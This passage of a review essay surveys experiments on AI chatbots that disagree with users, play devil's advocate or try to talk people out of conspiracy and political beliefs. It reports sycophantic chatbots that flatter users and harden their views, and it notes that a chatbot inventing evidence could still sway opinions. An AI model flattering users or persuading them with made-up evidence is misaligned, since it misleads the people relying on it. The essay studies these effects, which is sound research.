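| Mental workload | 4.37 | 4.53 | 3.79 | 3.98 |

Both kinds of satisfaction rose significantly, most of all among juniors. The changes in safety and mental workload could be due to chance, which is unsurprising with only 12 juniors. Some juniors said they felt less alone in disagreeing. One senior found the AI useful at first but increasingly ignored it.

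None of this shows that the groups decided better, because the tasks had no right answer and participants rated their own decisions. Lee and colleagues think the AI helped mainly by creating a more open atmosphere rather than through the content of its objections. A person alone with a chatbot would not get this benefit, because there are no quiet group members for the chatbot to encourage to speak.

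A larger study by the same team, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing sincerity. It involved 96 people in 24 groups. In half of the groups, the junior member could privately send objections to the AI, which paraphrased them and posted them as its own. The senior members did not know about this channel, so what looked to them like a machine's assigned objection was sometimes a colleague's dissent.

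The researchers expected this to protect juniors, but the juniors felt less safe than without any AI (3.17 against 4.25 out of 7). Several said the group had ignored what they sent. One senior said the AI's words carried less weight because it was not a person. This is some evidence that people discount an objection when they think it comes from a machine, even if a person was behind it. But the study did not test the same objections under the juniors' own names, and those might have failed too, since the groups' final decisions followed the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time.

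The 2026 paper adds little about the ordinary AI devil's advocate. The average and spread of the juniors' safety ratings match the 2025 figures to two decimal places, so the researchers probably reused the earlier groups.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, found a large benefit from a chatbot facilitator on a task with a right answer. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates in a hidden profile task. The chatbot, based on GPT-5, monitored the discussion and could summarise it, encourage quiet members or play devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It had no access to the candidates' ratings. All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of groups without the chatbot and 56.5% of groups with it, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

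The study cannot show how much of this came from the devil's advocate, because most participants received both summaries and objections. Groups with the chatbot were much more likely to vote unanimously, and only a unanimous group could be counted as correct. Some of the gain may therefore have come from persuading a last holdout to join two members who were already right, which is almost the opposite of encouraging dissent. The groups also disagreed from the start, since each member received information that pointed to a different candidate, so they were more like Greitemeyer's mixed groups than like a user whose chatbot has been agreeing with her.

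*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator based on GPT-4o got groups to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly affected the final choice. Córdova and colleagues suggest that their chatbot did better because it also dealt with information overload and premature agreement. That could be right, but the experiments also used different tasks and models.

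### Whether a chatbot can dissent sincerely

It is unclear whether a language model believes anything, but a designer does not have to settle that. A sincere dissenter has two useful properties that a devil's advocate lacks. She would have agreed if the evidence had looked different to her, and a good reply might change her mind. A chatbot that gives its own assessment can have both properties, at least roughly. It would tell Ana if the evidence favoured the bypass, and it could withdraw an objection that she answered well.

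A sycophantic chatbot's assessment depends on Ana's opinion as well as on the evidence. Gemini, for example, dismissed Allan Brooks's theory only when he described it neutrally in a new chat. A designer could have the model assess a neutrally worded version of the user's claim separately, without her opinion or the earlier messages. An assessment against her claim would then be better evidence that she was wrong than an objection from a chatbot in devil's advocate mode. But the assessment could still be mistaken, and trusting it would then make her beliefs less accurate.

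Ana might also discount the assessment because a machine produced it. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), students helped design an AI for team discussions. They thought its position outside the team would let it challenge people without personal friction, but would also give its judgements less weight in decisions. However, people in the source experiments described earlier saw AI sources of opposing messages as less biased than human ones.

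An assessment is less useful when the disagreement is about values. If Ana cares most about traffic and her neighbour cares most about the meadow that the road would cross, the chatbot can't settle the matter by reporting facts. The chatbot could instead pass on objections from people who hold them and name the source, unlike the AI that presented the juniors' messages as its own. The user would then get sincere dissent at second hand and could check that someone holds that view.

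Nemeth accepts one substitute for a real dissenter. In an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, whose staff decide which stock to buy, then spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong and have to answer questions about it. She thinks this is about as close to authentic dissent as a procedure can get. It is a much more demanding version of consider-the-opposite, and few chatbot users would do it for an ordinary opinion.

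None of these experiments compared the same objections presented as a chatbot's own assessment and as devil's advocacy. To run that test honestly, researchers would have to choose claims that the model assesses as false. They could show every user identical objections, tell only half the users that the chatbot was playing a role, and measure how much each group's certainty fell. If it fell equally in both groups, sincerity would matter less for chatbots than Nemeth's work suggests, and designers could concentrate on the arguments.

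## The view that evidence changes beliefs and disagreement alone does not

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who study how people form and revise beliefs, think people will revise even firmly held beliefs when someone answers their actual reasons with good evidence. Earlier attempts to correct such beliefs may have failed because the evidence was weak or too general. If they are right that the arguments are what matter, Ana's chatbot doesn't have to be sincere about the bypass, and she doesn't have to work out the objections herself. But a chatbot that objects without evidence will do little to change her mind.

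In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested the view on conspiracy theories, which are notoriously hard to correct. On one influential account, people hold these theories because they meet a psychological need that facts don't meet. The researchers asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it by answering those reasons. Following a correction in September 2026, the main analyses cover 2,044 believers. The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot claims they checked as true and none as false.

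But the chatbot in these conversations was also polite and patient, it wrote at length, and the instructions described it as neutral. Any of these, rather than the evidence, could have changed people's minds.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

In *Just the Facts*, published in November 2026, the same three researchers tried to find out which parts of the conversations were needed to reduce belief. They compared a standard version with others that each changed one thing. A part was unnecessary if belief fell just as far without it, and contributed to the effect if belief fell much less.

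In the first experiment, 1,290 participants in the United States each described a conspiracy theory and their reasons for believing it, and an AI restated the belief in one sentence. Participants rated the sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers kept only those who answered 50 or more. After three rounds of conversation with GPT-4, participants rated the sentence again.

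| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) | Share of believers who ended below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 | 16.5% |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 17.5% |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 | 19.5% |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 | 15.0% |
| Aim to persuade disclosed | 9.1 | 14.8% |
| Rated sentence left out the person's evidence | 13.3 | 19.0% |
| Belief rated before the person gave detailed evidence | 10.3 | 20.3% |
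| AI told to argue without facts or reasoning | 3.8 | 5.7% |

Only the last version clearly differed from the standard one. This counts against several other explanations of the 2024 result. If long replies had worn people down, halving them should have weakened the effect. If a friendly tone had disarmed people, the version that only informed them should have done worse, because the AI made far less effort to build rapport in it. People's belief also fell just as far when the sentence they rated didn't mention their own evidence, which suggests they weren't just conceding that this evidence was poor while still believing the theory.

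The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard dialogue and by 11.8 after a single message that answered the participant's reasons. It fell by only 1.4 points among people who chatted with the AI about firefighters, pets or the medical system, so regression to the mean alone doesn't explain the falls in the other two groups. The single message had about 79% of the dialogue's effect, although the true figure could plausibly be from 58% to 101%.

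Costello and his colleagues caution that their sample was large enough to reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points from the standard version, which is more than half of its effect. Disclosing the aim to persuade might have reduced the effect by a few points without their detecting it. Tone, framing and length may therefore still make some difference, though the researchers can say with some confidence that every version except the one without facts kept at least half of the effect.

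Most participants also remained believers. In the first experiment's standard dialogue, the average rating fell from 80.5 to 69.6, still well on the "true" side of the scale. Participants in both experiments gave their final rating right after the conversation, so the evidence that the change lasts comes from the 2024 study.

### What bare disagreement achieved

The version without facts is the most useful one for judging a devil's advocate mode because it tests disagreement without supporting arguments. The instructions told the AI to make clear that it believed the theory was false, but barred it from using counterevidence, alternative explanations or reasoning of any kind.

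GPT-4 used stories, comparisons and appeals to feeling in place of specific, checkable claims. The conversations contained 0.7 such claims on average, compared with 12.5 in the standard version. One participant was certain that an elite planned to reduce the world's population. GPT-4 told them that fear can make shadows look like monsters until someone turns on the light, and their belief rating stayed at 100. In 91% of these conversations, GPT-4's first message acknowledged the participant's emotions or asked them to think of the people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks.

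Belief fell by 3.8 points. In the second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points without any discussion of the theory. If the same drift occurred here, bare disagreement lowered belief by about 2.4 points and the standard dialogue by about 9.5, or roughly four times as much. (The comparison is rough because the 1.4 comes from a different sample.)

This is also evidence against the idea that considering the opposite works by averaging. If it did, a chatbot that declared the theory false should have greatly reduced people's belief in it, but their belief changed very little.

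It is an imperfect test of disagreement alone, though. Some participants may not have noticed that the AI disagreed with them, since about 13% of those who explained their ratings seemed to think it had taken their side. Another 24% complained that it was superficial or off the subject, compared with 4% in the other versions. A chatbot that plainly stated its disagreement and said nothing more might have done better. But some of the stories made an argument indirectly. One reply asked a participant to think how hard it is for a few friends to keep a secret, let alone a global group over centuries.

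The instruction also removed facts, sources and logic all at once. A closer look at the conversations gives some reason to doubt that the facts were what lowered belief, despite the title of *Just the Facts*. Belief did not fall significantly more when checkable facts made up a larger share of the AI's claims. It did fall more when the AI reasoned more about what would follow if the theory were true, by about 1.5 points for every extra ten percentage points of such claims. One such argument is that thousands of people would have had to keep a faked moon landing secret for more than 50 years. Belief fell less when more of the claims were moral or political. Nobody assigned these proportions at random, so they are only a hint, but they suggest that a chatbot should explain why a fact counts against the user's reasons, and not just list it.

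### What a devil's advocate mode would need

Suppose Ana's chatbot tells her that it disagrees about the bypass and asks her to think of the families who live along the route. Judging by the version without facts, her opinion would probably barely change. If the chatbot told her instead that traffic on a similar road returned to its old level within five years, and explained why that might happen in her town, she would have evidence she could use. The chatbot could be brief, because the half-length version used fewer than 600 words over three replies. It also wouldn't need to argue with her, because the version that only informed people worked about as well as the one that tried to persuade them.

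The debate version bears on Nemeth's claim that disagreement loses its force when someone is assigned to disagree. Participants read that they would debate the AI and that each side would try to persuade the other. The AI had an openly assigned role, like a devil's advocate, and belief still fell by 11.9 points. The role alone therefore does not seem to cancel the effect of an opponent's good evidence on beliefs. Nemeth measured how widely people thought rather than whether their beliefs changed, so both results could be right.

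There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this version. First, the instructions for both this version and the one that disclosed the aim to persuade still told participants to remember that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, so neither version removed the AI's appearance of neutrality. Second, participants had no reason to think that the AI would have argued for the theory if they had doubted it, as a devil's advocate mode would.

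A mode like that also has to object to true beliefs, for which there may be no good counterevidence. The experiments offer only limited evidence about this. The AI argued against whatever theory participants named, and a separate, web-searching model later classed 70% of the beliefs in the first experiment and 73% in the second as false or mostly false. Among people whose beliefs were classed that way, the first experiment's standard dialogue lowered belief by 13.4 points, compared with 11.0 for everyone on the same adjusted measure. Across the versions that used evidence, belief that the moon landings were faked fell by about 20 points. Belief did not fall among 17 people who talked about MKUltra, a programme of mind-control experiments that the CIA really ran. That group is too small to prove much, but the pattern is what one would expect if the strength of the evidence mattered.

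A chatbot that makes up its evidence could still change users' beliefs, since the invented firefighter study also changed people's opinions. If built-in disagreement works because of the evidence it presents, requiring the chatbot to object every time could lead it to exaggerate the evidence against users who are right.

### Which believers moved

The conversations lowered belief more among people who trusted AI more, but most of the effect did not depend on trust. Costello and his colleagues pooled the second experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people, and estimated that belief fell by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust in AI and by 17.4 points among those with fairly high trust.

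The dialogue weakened even the beliefs that people considered important, though perhaps by less than others. In the second experiment, it lowered beliefs that people called very or extremely important to their view of the world by 9.8 points more than the unrelated chat did, and other beliefs by 14.7 points more. The gap could be due to chance, but if it is real, a third less movement on the beliefs that matter most to people would be a noticeable limitation.

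Believers who had already heard many arguments against their theory, or had discussed it with people who disagreed, changed their beliefs about as much as the rest. This is encouraging for designers of disagreeing chatbots, since most users with strong opinions have met opposition before. But believers who thought the arguments they had heard were weak changed their beliefs less. Perhaps they had heard only poor arguments and expected the AI's to be poor too. Or they may be people who find fault with any unwelcome argument, as the students in the death penalty experiments did. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because nobody asked participants whether the AI's arguments were new to them.

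### Whether it matters who seems to be speaking

If a message persuades people almost entirely through its content, the same words should persuade equally well whoever seems to have written them. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people who held a conspiracy belief or some other idea that most experts reject. GPT-4o argued against the belief for two rounds. Some participants read that they were talking to an AI, and others to an expert. According to PsyPost, conspiracy beliefs fell by about 12 points and the other beliefs by about 6, and the label made no difference.

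The label may not have been very convincing, however. Only 45% of the "expert" group later described the speaker as human, and 21% mentioned that it might have been an AI. With so many people unconvinced, even a real effect of talking to a human could be hard to detect.

A later experiment used a more definite deception and got a different result. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Some knew it was an AI, while others believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The chatbot had the same instructions for both groups. Belief in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew it was an AI and by about 13 among those who thought it was human, and rose slightly in the control group.

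The researchers had expected the opposite, because other studies had found that people see machines as more neutral. Their own participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and felt that it threatened their freedom more. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI when the subject is their health, or that opinions of chatbots have worsened since the earlier studies. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

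The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who suspected that their human partner wasn't human, but had no matching group to exclude among those who knew they were talking to an AI. If suspicious people are also harder to persuade, excluding them would make the human label look more persuasive than it was. The excluded people resembled the remaining participants in age, education and initial belief, so their exclusion probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

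The evidence from shorter texts is no clearer. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that the labels made messages about policy proposals no less persuasive. But in *Label Over Logic?* (2026), such labels did sway people's judgements of fallacious arguments. People's beliefs about a particular AI may matter more than the fact that it is an AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who had come to see the model as politically biased found it about 0.3 standard deviations less persuasive. They were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

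A strict version of the view, in which only the content counts, is therefore hard to maintain. Removing the evidence made the drop in belief about 7 points smaller in *Just the Facts*, and knowing that the speaker was an AI made it about 6 points smaller in the COVID-19 experiment. The experiments involved different beliefs and different people, but the figures are close enough to show that the source can matter a good deal. Still, belief fell by 7 points when people knew the speaker was an AI and it gave evidence, while an AI without evidence lowered belief very little, even when people thought it was neutral.

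In everyday use, people have past experience with their chatbot, which these experiments leave out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that participants usually meet the AI for the first time in the experiment, and that nobody had systematically varied its actual or apparent accuracy. Ana has used her chatbot for months. If it has praised every idea she brought to it, she might take a sudden objection very seriously, or attribute it to a setting she had forgotten to switch off.

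### Election fraud and the limits of checkable facts

William Conway's University of Maryland thesis, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT* (2025), is a small study with a contrary result. Conway recruited 25 people who had supported Donald Trump in 2020 and thought fraud had affected the result. Fifteen of them discussed that belief with a chatbot for three rounds, and the other ten discussed their favourite kind of music. Average confidence that the election was fraudulent went from 81.7 to 81.9 out of 100. The median change was zero, although one person's confidence fell by 40 points and another's rose by 20.

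Conway concludes that brief factual rebuttals rarely shift beliefs rooted in party identity and moral conviction. That may be true, but his participants received few factual rebuttals. He instructed the chatbot to focus on open-ended questions with people who believed strongly in the fraud and to present clear evidence to those with moderate beliefs. The chatbot also strayed from its instructions and cited no sources. One participant complained that it "never gave me any facts to review and ponder", and another compared it to detectives interrogating a suspect. In content, these conversations were closer to the version without facts than to the standard dialogue, so their failure fits Costello's view about as well as it fits Conway's.

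The sample is also very small, with only 15 people, and their answers varied so much that the data are compatible with an average fall of nearly 8 points. That is about how far very important beliefs fell in the first experiment of *Just the Facts*. Belief in election fraud also fell on average there in the conversations that used evidence, although only a few dozen participants had chosen the subject. The thesis is better evidence about Socratic chatbots. Questions alone may not change a user's firm belief, because she already has answers to them.

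Other beliefs tied to identity do seem to respond to evidence. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports a reduction in beliefs that have been central to prejudice against Jews for centuries. Evidence matters in ordinary politics too. *Just the Facts* cites experiments by Lin and colleagues on the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, in which AI canvassers became far less persuasive when they could not make factual claims. It also cites work by Hackenburg and colleagues on British political issues, where telling an AI to use plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective strategy. Rathje and colleagues similarly separated facts from validation when they tested sycophantic chatbots.

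The finding extends beyond conspiracy theories, but all of these cases concern public questions with a large written record. A model can use that record to answer almost any reason a believer gives, which few human opponents could do. Questions of value have less of a record. A chatbot could tell Ana what the meadow means to people who walk there, which might be new to her, but no fact would show that she was wrong to care more about traffic. Boissin told PsyPost that her team plans to study beliefs without a clear true or false answer, and that some beliefs may be tied more to group loyalty than to misunderstanding the facts.

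In a private quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's account. It can't look up whether a user's sister meant to insult her at dinner. If it takes the sister's side anyway, it has little evidence to offer, and *Just the Facts* suggests that disagreement of this kind does little to change conspiracy beliefs. Yet in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, disapproving replies left people much less sure that they were in the right than affirming replies did. Perhaps people care more about being judged in a quarrel than about being contradicted over the moon landing. The disapproving replies also mentioned the other person's point of view more often, which may be the evidence a user lacks in a quarrel.

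## Whether people revise their views when a chatbot disagrees

Chatbots have a harder time changing opinions on gun control or defence spending than the belief that the moon landing was faked, because such opinions depend on values as well as facts and each side has a real case. In one set of experiments, disagreement from a chatbot made political opinions slightly more moderate. Another large experiment found no detectable effect. In a small study, more than half of the participants who faced an opposing chatbot changed their answer. Few results suggest that arguing with people makes their views more extreme.

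### Three experiments on political opinions

Steve Rathje and colleagues ran the most direct tests, three experiments with 3,285 people in total, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm one group's views on gun control, and to question another group's views and open them up to other perspectives. A third group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, and a control group talked to it about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after the conversation. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the issues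 of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Iyer reports that, compared with the control group, the sycophantic chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 points and the disagreeable one lowered it by 2.28 points. On a 0 to 100 scale of support, the drop would take someone from 80 to about 78. If both figures come from the same experiment, the two chatbot groups differed by about five points in extremity, and a little under half of that gap was due to the disagreement.

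The unprompted chatbot did not make users' opinions significantly more extreme, so on these issues there was little hardening for the disagreeable chatbot to prevent. Instead, it softened opinions that would otherwise have stayed about the same.

The researchers state in their abstract that the disagreeable chatbot reduced both extremity and certainty, but according to some press reports it did no better than the control conversation. Those reports can't be right about extremity in every experiment, since the 2.28-point fall is measured against the control group. But the effect may have been less consistent than the abstract implies, because Conlon and Schwardmann write that the explicitly sycophantic and anti-sycophantic versions "sometimes" shifted attitudes. The fall in extremity is therefore probably real, but it is small, and designers should not count on it for every topic. The evidence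 for a fall in certainty is weaker, because the published summaries give no figure for it.

### Facts and validation

A sycophantic chatbot usually praises a user's view, such as support for gun control, and also gives facts that favour it. In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the two. They divided 1,183 people among a control group, sycophantic chatbots with and without facts, and disagreeable chatbots with and without facts. The chatbots used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

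When the chatbots supplied facts, people ended up with more extreme views after talking to the sycophantic one than after talking to the disagreeable one. When the chatbots supplied no facts, the side they took made no detectable difference. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation drove people's enjoyment.

This fits the argument-pool explanation well and agrees with *Just the Facts*, in which a chatbot that argued without evidence hardly weakened conspiracy beliefs. It is weaker evidence that disagreement alone has no effect, because five equal groups would have had fewer than 240 people each, and effects of two or three points are easy to miss in groups that small.

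If the result holds, a chatbot that disagrees without giving facts would make the conversation less enjoyable for the user without changing her opinion. A kind chatbot that gave her facts from both sides might be both more enjoyable and more likely to change her opinion. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was close to the second kind. Its tone was more agreeable than disagreeable and more flattering than critical in all 30 of their tasks, yet it brought people's choices closer together.

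The disagreeable chatbots had an effect even though people saw them as highly biased, much as students in the death penalty experiments learned from studies they rated as poor. Seeing the chatbots as biased may have made the effect smaller. People consistently picked the sycophantic chatbots when given the choice, so the laboratory result applies only to users who put up with the disagreement.

A chatbot's agreement may affect people's confidence more than its disagreement does. In a 2026 study at the University of Michigan, 482 adults considered personal dilemmas. A chatbot's agreement made them more confident, but its disagreement did not significantly lower their confidence. Built-in disagreement can still prevent entrenchment without lowering confidence, as long as it keeps confidence from rising without good reason. If personal quarrels work like these dilemmas, the gap that Cheng and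 colleagues found between approving and disapproving chatbots came more from the approval than from the disapproval.

### Disagreement from a member of one's own party

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, found no change in people's positions. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each picked a political issue that mattered to them and described their view of it. GPT-4.1 condensed the description into a short statement, which they could correct before rating how much they agreed with it. They then discussed the issue for up to four exchanges with a chatbot that spoke as a Democrat or a Republican and either shared or opposed their view. For example, a Democrat who disliked American tariff policy might talk to a chatbot speaking as a Republican who also disliked it, or as a fellow Democrat who defended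 it.

Afterwards, people whose chatbot had disagreed with them held no less extreme positions than people who had talked to a member of their own party who agreed with them. Each group had about 500 people, enough to detect a large effect. The experiment had no control group that discussed something unrelated, but this matters less than usual. If disagreement softens opinions and agreement hardens them, the difference between these two groups should be easier to see than the difference between either group and a control group.

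The way Kim and colleagues measured positions may have missed some changes in people's views. People rated a statement that was made from their own words and that they had recently approved, so lowering their rating might have felt like admitting a mistake. Most ratings were presumably already high, which left an agreeing chatbot little room to raise them. People had also chosen the issue because they cared about it, and may have heard the usual arguments many times.

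People's views of the two parties did change. Those who heard a member of their own party disagree felt less warmly towards that party and thought its members were further from their own view. Those who heard an opponent agree felt warmer towards the other party, and the gap between their feelings for the two parties shrank by about 11%. Participants apparently took the chatbot's stance as information about Democrats and Republicans rather than as a reason to reconsider their views on tariffs. A party label, much like the label "devil's advocate", gives users an easy way to explain an objection.

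Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,627 of the participants again at least four weeks later. By then almost every difference between the groups had disappeared, except that people who had met a disagreeing member of their own party still saw themselves as further from the party.

### An opposing chatbot and a balanced one

The largest shift was in the smallest study, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 83 students whether economic growth helps environmental protection and had them discuss the question with a GPT-3.5 chatbot for five to ten rounds. An opposing chatbot answered every argument with a counterargument, a reinforcing one added an argument for the student's side, and a balanced one gave one argument for each side.

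| Chatbot | Students | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 27 | 16 (59%) |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 9 (33%) |
| Balanced | 29 | 9 (31%) |

The opposing chatbot beat the balanced one by a narrowly significant margin (*p* < 0.05). The difference between the opposing chatbot and the reinforcing one falls just short of significance by the same test (*p* ≈ 0.06). The paper's summary calls both differences significant, but its detailed results support only the first.

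A third of the students changed their answer after talking to a chatbot that agreed with everything they said. The agreement probably did not cause these changes. The students were answering a broad question in their own words, Song and colleagues counted a move from "I agree" to "I am not sure" as a change, and many students may not have had a settled view. The difference between the groups, about 26 to 28 percentage points, is therefore the better estimate of the effect of opposition, though it is very uncertain because there were so few students.

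The balanced chatbot did poorly even though it supplied as many counterarguments in each round as the opposing one. A student might start with three arguments for her view and one against, and hear only new arguments over five rounds. The opposing chatbot would leave her with three for and six against, so a third of her arguments would support her view. The balanced chatbot would give her the same five objections but also five arguments for her view, leaving her with eight for and six against, or 57% in support.

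That can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the reinforcing chatbot, which would leave her with eight arguments for and one against, should have changed fewer minds than the balanced one, but it changed about as many. The opposing chatbot also told students that it disagreed with them, which the balanced one never did. Perhaps students found it easier to set aside an objection when it came with an argument for their own side.

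Social pressure may also have played a role. A researcher watched the students' shared screens throughout the session, and students may have found it uncomfortable to keep contradicting a chatbot in front of someone else. Song and colleagues did not ask for their opinions again later in private, so it is unclear how many of the changes lasted. In the Karlsruhe experiment on dividing money, people moderated their choices in groups but largely reversed this once they were alone.

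The students trusted the opposing chatbot less than the other two but often described it as better at reasoning. After the chatbot conversation, they discussed the same question with a person who followed a script and always disagreed with them at first. Students who had used the reinforcing chatbot expressed agreement with this person in 49% of the exchanges that contained an argument, compared with 31% for those who had used the opposing one. Practice with an opponent may have made students readier to defend whatever view they now held. Agreement is a rough measure of willingness to revise a view, since people can agree out of politeness, but this result goes against the idea that a chatbot that disagrees makes its users more open to the next person who does.

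### How much detail and how much confidence

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied how specific and how confident the AI's responses were. Their 304 American participants judged factual claims and statements of opinion on a slider from 0% to 100%, read one AI response about each, and could then move the slider again. They could not choose exactly 50%, so everyone had to take a side. On matters of opinion, the AI was equally likely to support or oppose the participant's first answer.

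The detailed responses contained more facts, statistics and citations. The less confident responses used words such as "might" and "possibly", and the most confident used words such as "clearly" and "proven". Wu and colleagues recorded belief switches, meaning whether people crossed to the other side, and belief shifts, meaning how far people moved towards or away from the AI's position. If a woman starts at 80% and the AI opposes her, moving to 60% is a shift of 20 points without a switch. Moving to 40% is a shift of 40 points and also a switch.

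Detailed responses with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident responses also moved people along the scale but were less likely to make them switch sides. Perhaps a flat contradiction makes readers less sure of their view but unwilling to give in. This suggests that built-in disagreement should cite specific facts and admit some doubt.

How far this extends to conversations is unclear, because each participant saw only one reply to each claim and could not respond. Participants also saw the AI agree with them on some opinions and disagree on others, so it may have seemed to be giving its own assessment, unlike a chatbot that always plays devil's advocate. The reported effects include both agreeing and disagreeing responses, so they do not isolate the effect of disagreement.

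### Does disagreement backfire?

Backfire is movement away from an opposing argument, as when a supporter of gun control hears the case against it and ends up supporting it more strongly. The best-known field result comes from *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), by Christopher Bail and colleagues. They paid Democrats and Republicans to spend a month following a Twitter account that reposted messages from the other side. Republicans became substantially more conservative. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change could be due to chance.

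A chatbot with a disagreement feature can respond to what a user thinks, whereas the Twitter accounts only passed on messages from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Those messages may have reminded Republicans why they disliked liberals without addressing the reasons for their own views. But Bail's participants saw such messages every day for a month, while most people in the chatbot experiments had one short conversation. Those experiments can't rule out that daily disagreement from a chatbot would have the same effect as the Twitter messages.

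Research since 2010 has rarely found a backfire effect, at least from factual corrections. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a study from that year by Nyhan and Reifler, in which corrections in news stories sometimes strengthened misperceptions. Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on dozens of polarised issues with thousands of people, and beliefs generally moved towards the facts.

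Wise and colleagues suspected that a clash of values might make people hold their views more strongly, even where a factual correction would not. In 2024 they had 336 people rate on an eight-point scale whether the United States should spend less or more on defence. Participants then exchanged at least six messages with one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4 Turbo, and gave their rating again. The chatbots gave the same budget facts with different framing. One argued for a smaller budget and stressed what the money could do for schools and healthcare, one argued for a larger budget, and one was neutral.

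On average, people moved in the direction their chatbot favoured. This complicates the conclusion that only facts matter, since the facts were the same throughout. However, someone who had never thought of defence spending as money that schools could use would have learned a new reason, even from the same figures.

The signs of backfire come from subgroups of the sample. A third of conservatives held their original preference more strongly after talking with the chatbot that argued for cutting spending, as did more than half of liberals after talking with the one that argued for raising it. Wise and colleagues suggest that backfire may be more common when values clash than when someone corrects a fact.

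Shares like these can mislead without a baseline. Suppose that 30 out of 100 liberals move further towards cuts after arguing with a chatbot that argues for higher spending. If 30 out of another 100 do the same after a neutral conversation, the argument caused no backfire, because that many would have moved anyway. If only 10 do, the argument caused about 20 of the 30 shifts. Even among the students whose chatbot agreed with them, a third changed their answer, which shows how large this variation can be.

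The study has other weaknesses as evidence of backfire. It covered one issue, and Wise and colleagues call it exploratory. They also left out 178 of the 514 people they recruited, because of connection errors, too few messages or unfinished surveys. If people who disliked their chatbot were more likely to leave, those who stayed may have been unusually patient or keen to argue. The result justifies running a larger test with several issues, but not yet avoiding disagreement.

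Some apparent backfire is probably misunderstanding. Wu and colleagues found surprisingly many cases in which people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread which side it was on. These cases were also more common when the AI sounded unsure. A man who mistakes a hesitant objection for support may become more confident, which would look like backfire in a study that records only his answers before and after. Something similar may have happened in the experiment with Democrats and Republicans. People who talked to a disagreeing member of the other party seemed to feel less divided from that party, but this effect disappeared when Kim and colleagues looked only at those who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. A chatbot that disagrees politely may need to say plainly that it disagrees.

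### Why the results differ

| Study | Topic | Length | Facts | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues, experiments 1 and 2 | Gun control, abortion, immigration, healthcare | Short conversation | Not varied | Chat about pets | Extremity fell slightly, though perhaps not in every comparison |
| Rathje and colleagues, experiment 3 | Political issues | Short conversation | With or without | Sycophantic chatbot | Less extreme with facts, no detectable difference without |
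| Kim and colleagues | An issue each person chose | Up to 4 exchanges | Not varied | Agreeing member of own party | No change in positions |
| Song and colleagues | Growth and the environment | 5 to 10 rounds | Arguments in every round | Balanced or reinforcing chatbot | More changes of answer than with the balanced chatbot |
| Wu and colleagues | Factual claims and opinions | One response | Low or high detail | Other styles of response | Detailed, moderately confident responses changed beliefs most |
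| Wise and colleagues | Defence spending | At least 6 messages | Same in all versions | Neutral chatbot | Average moved the chatbot's way, with possible backfire in some groups |

The length of the conversation does not explain much. A single response shifted people's views in Wu's experiment, while up to four exchanges changed no positions in Kim's. None of these studies randomly varied the length, so longer conversations might still matter within a given design.

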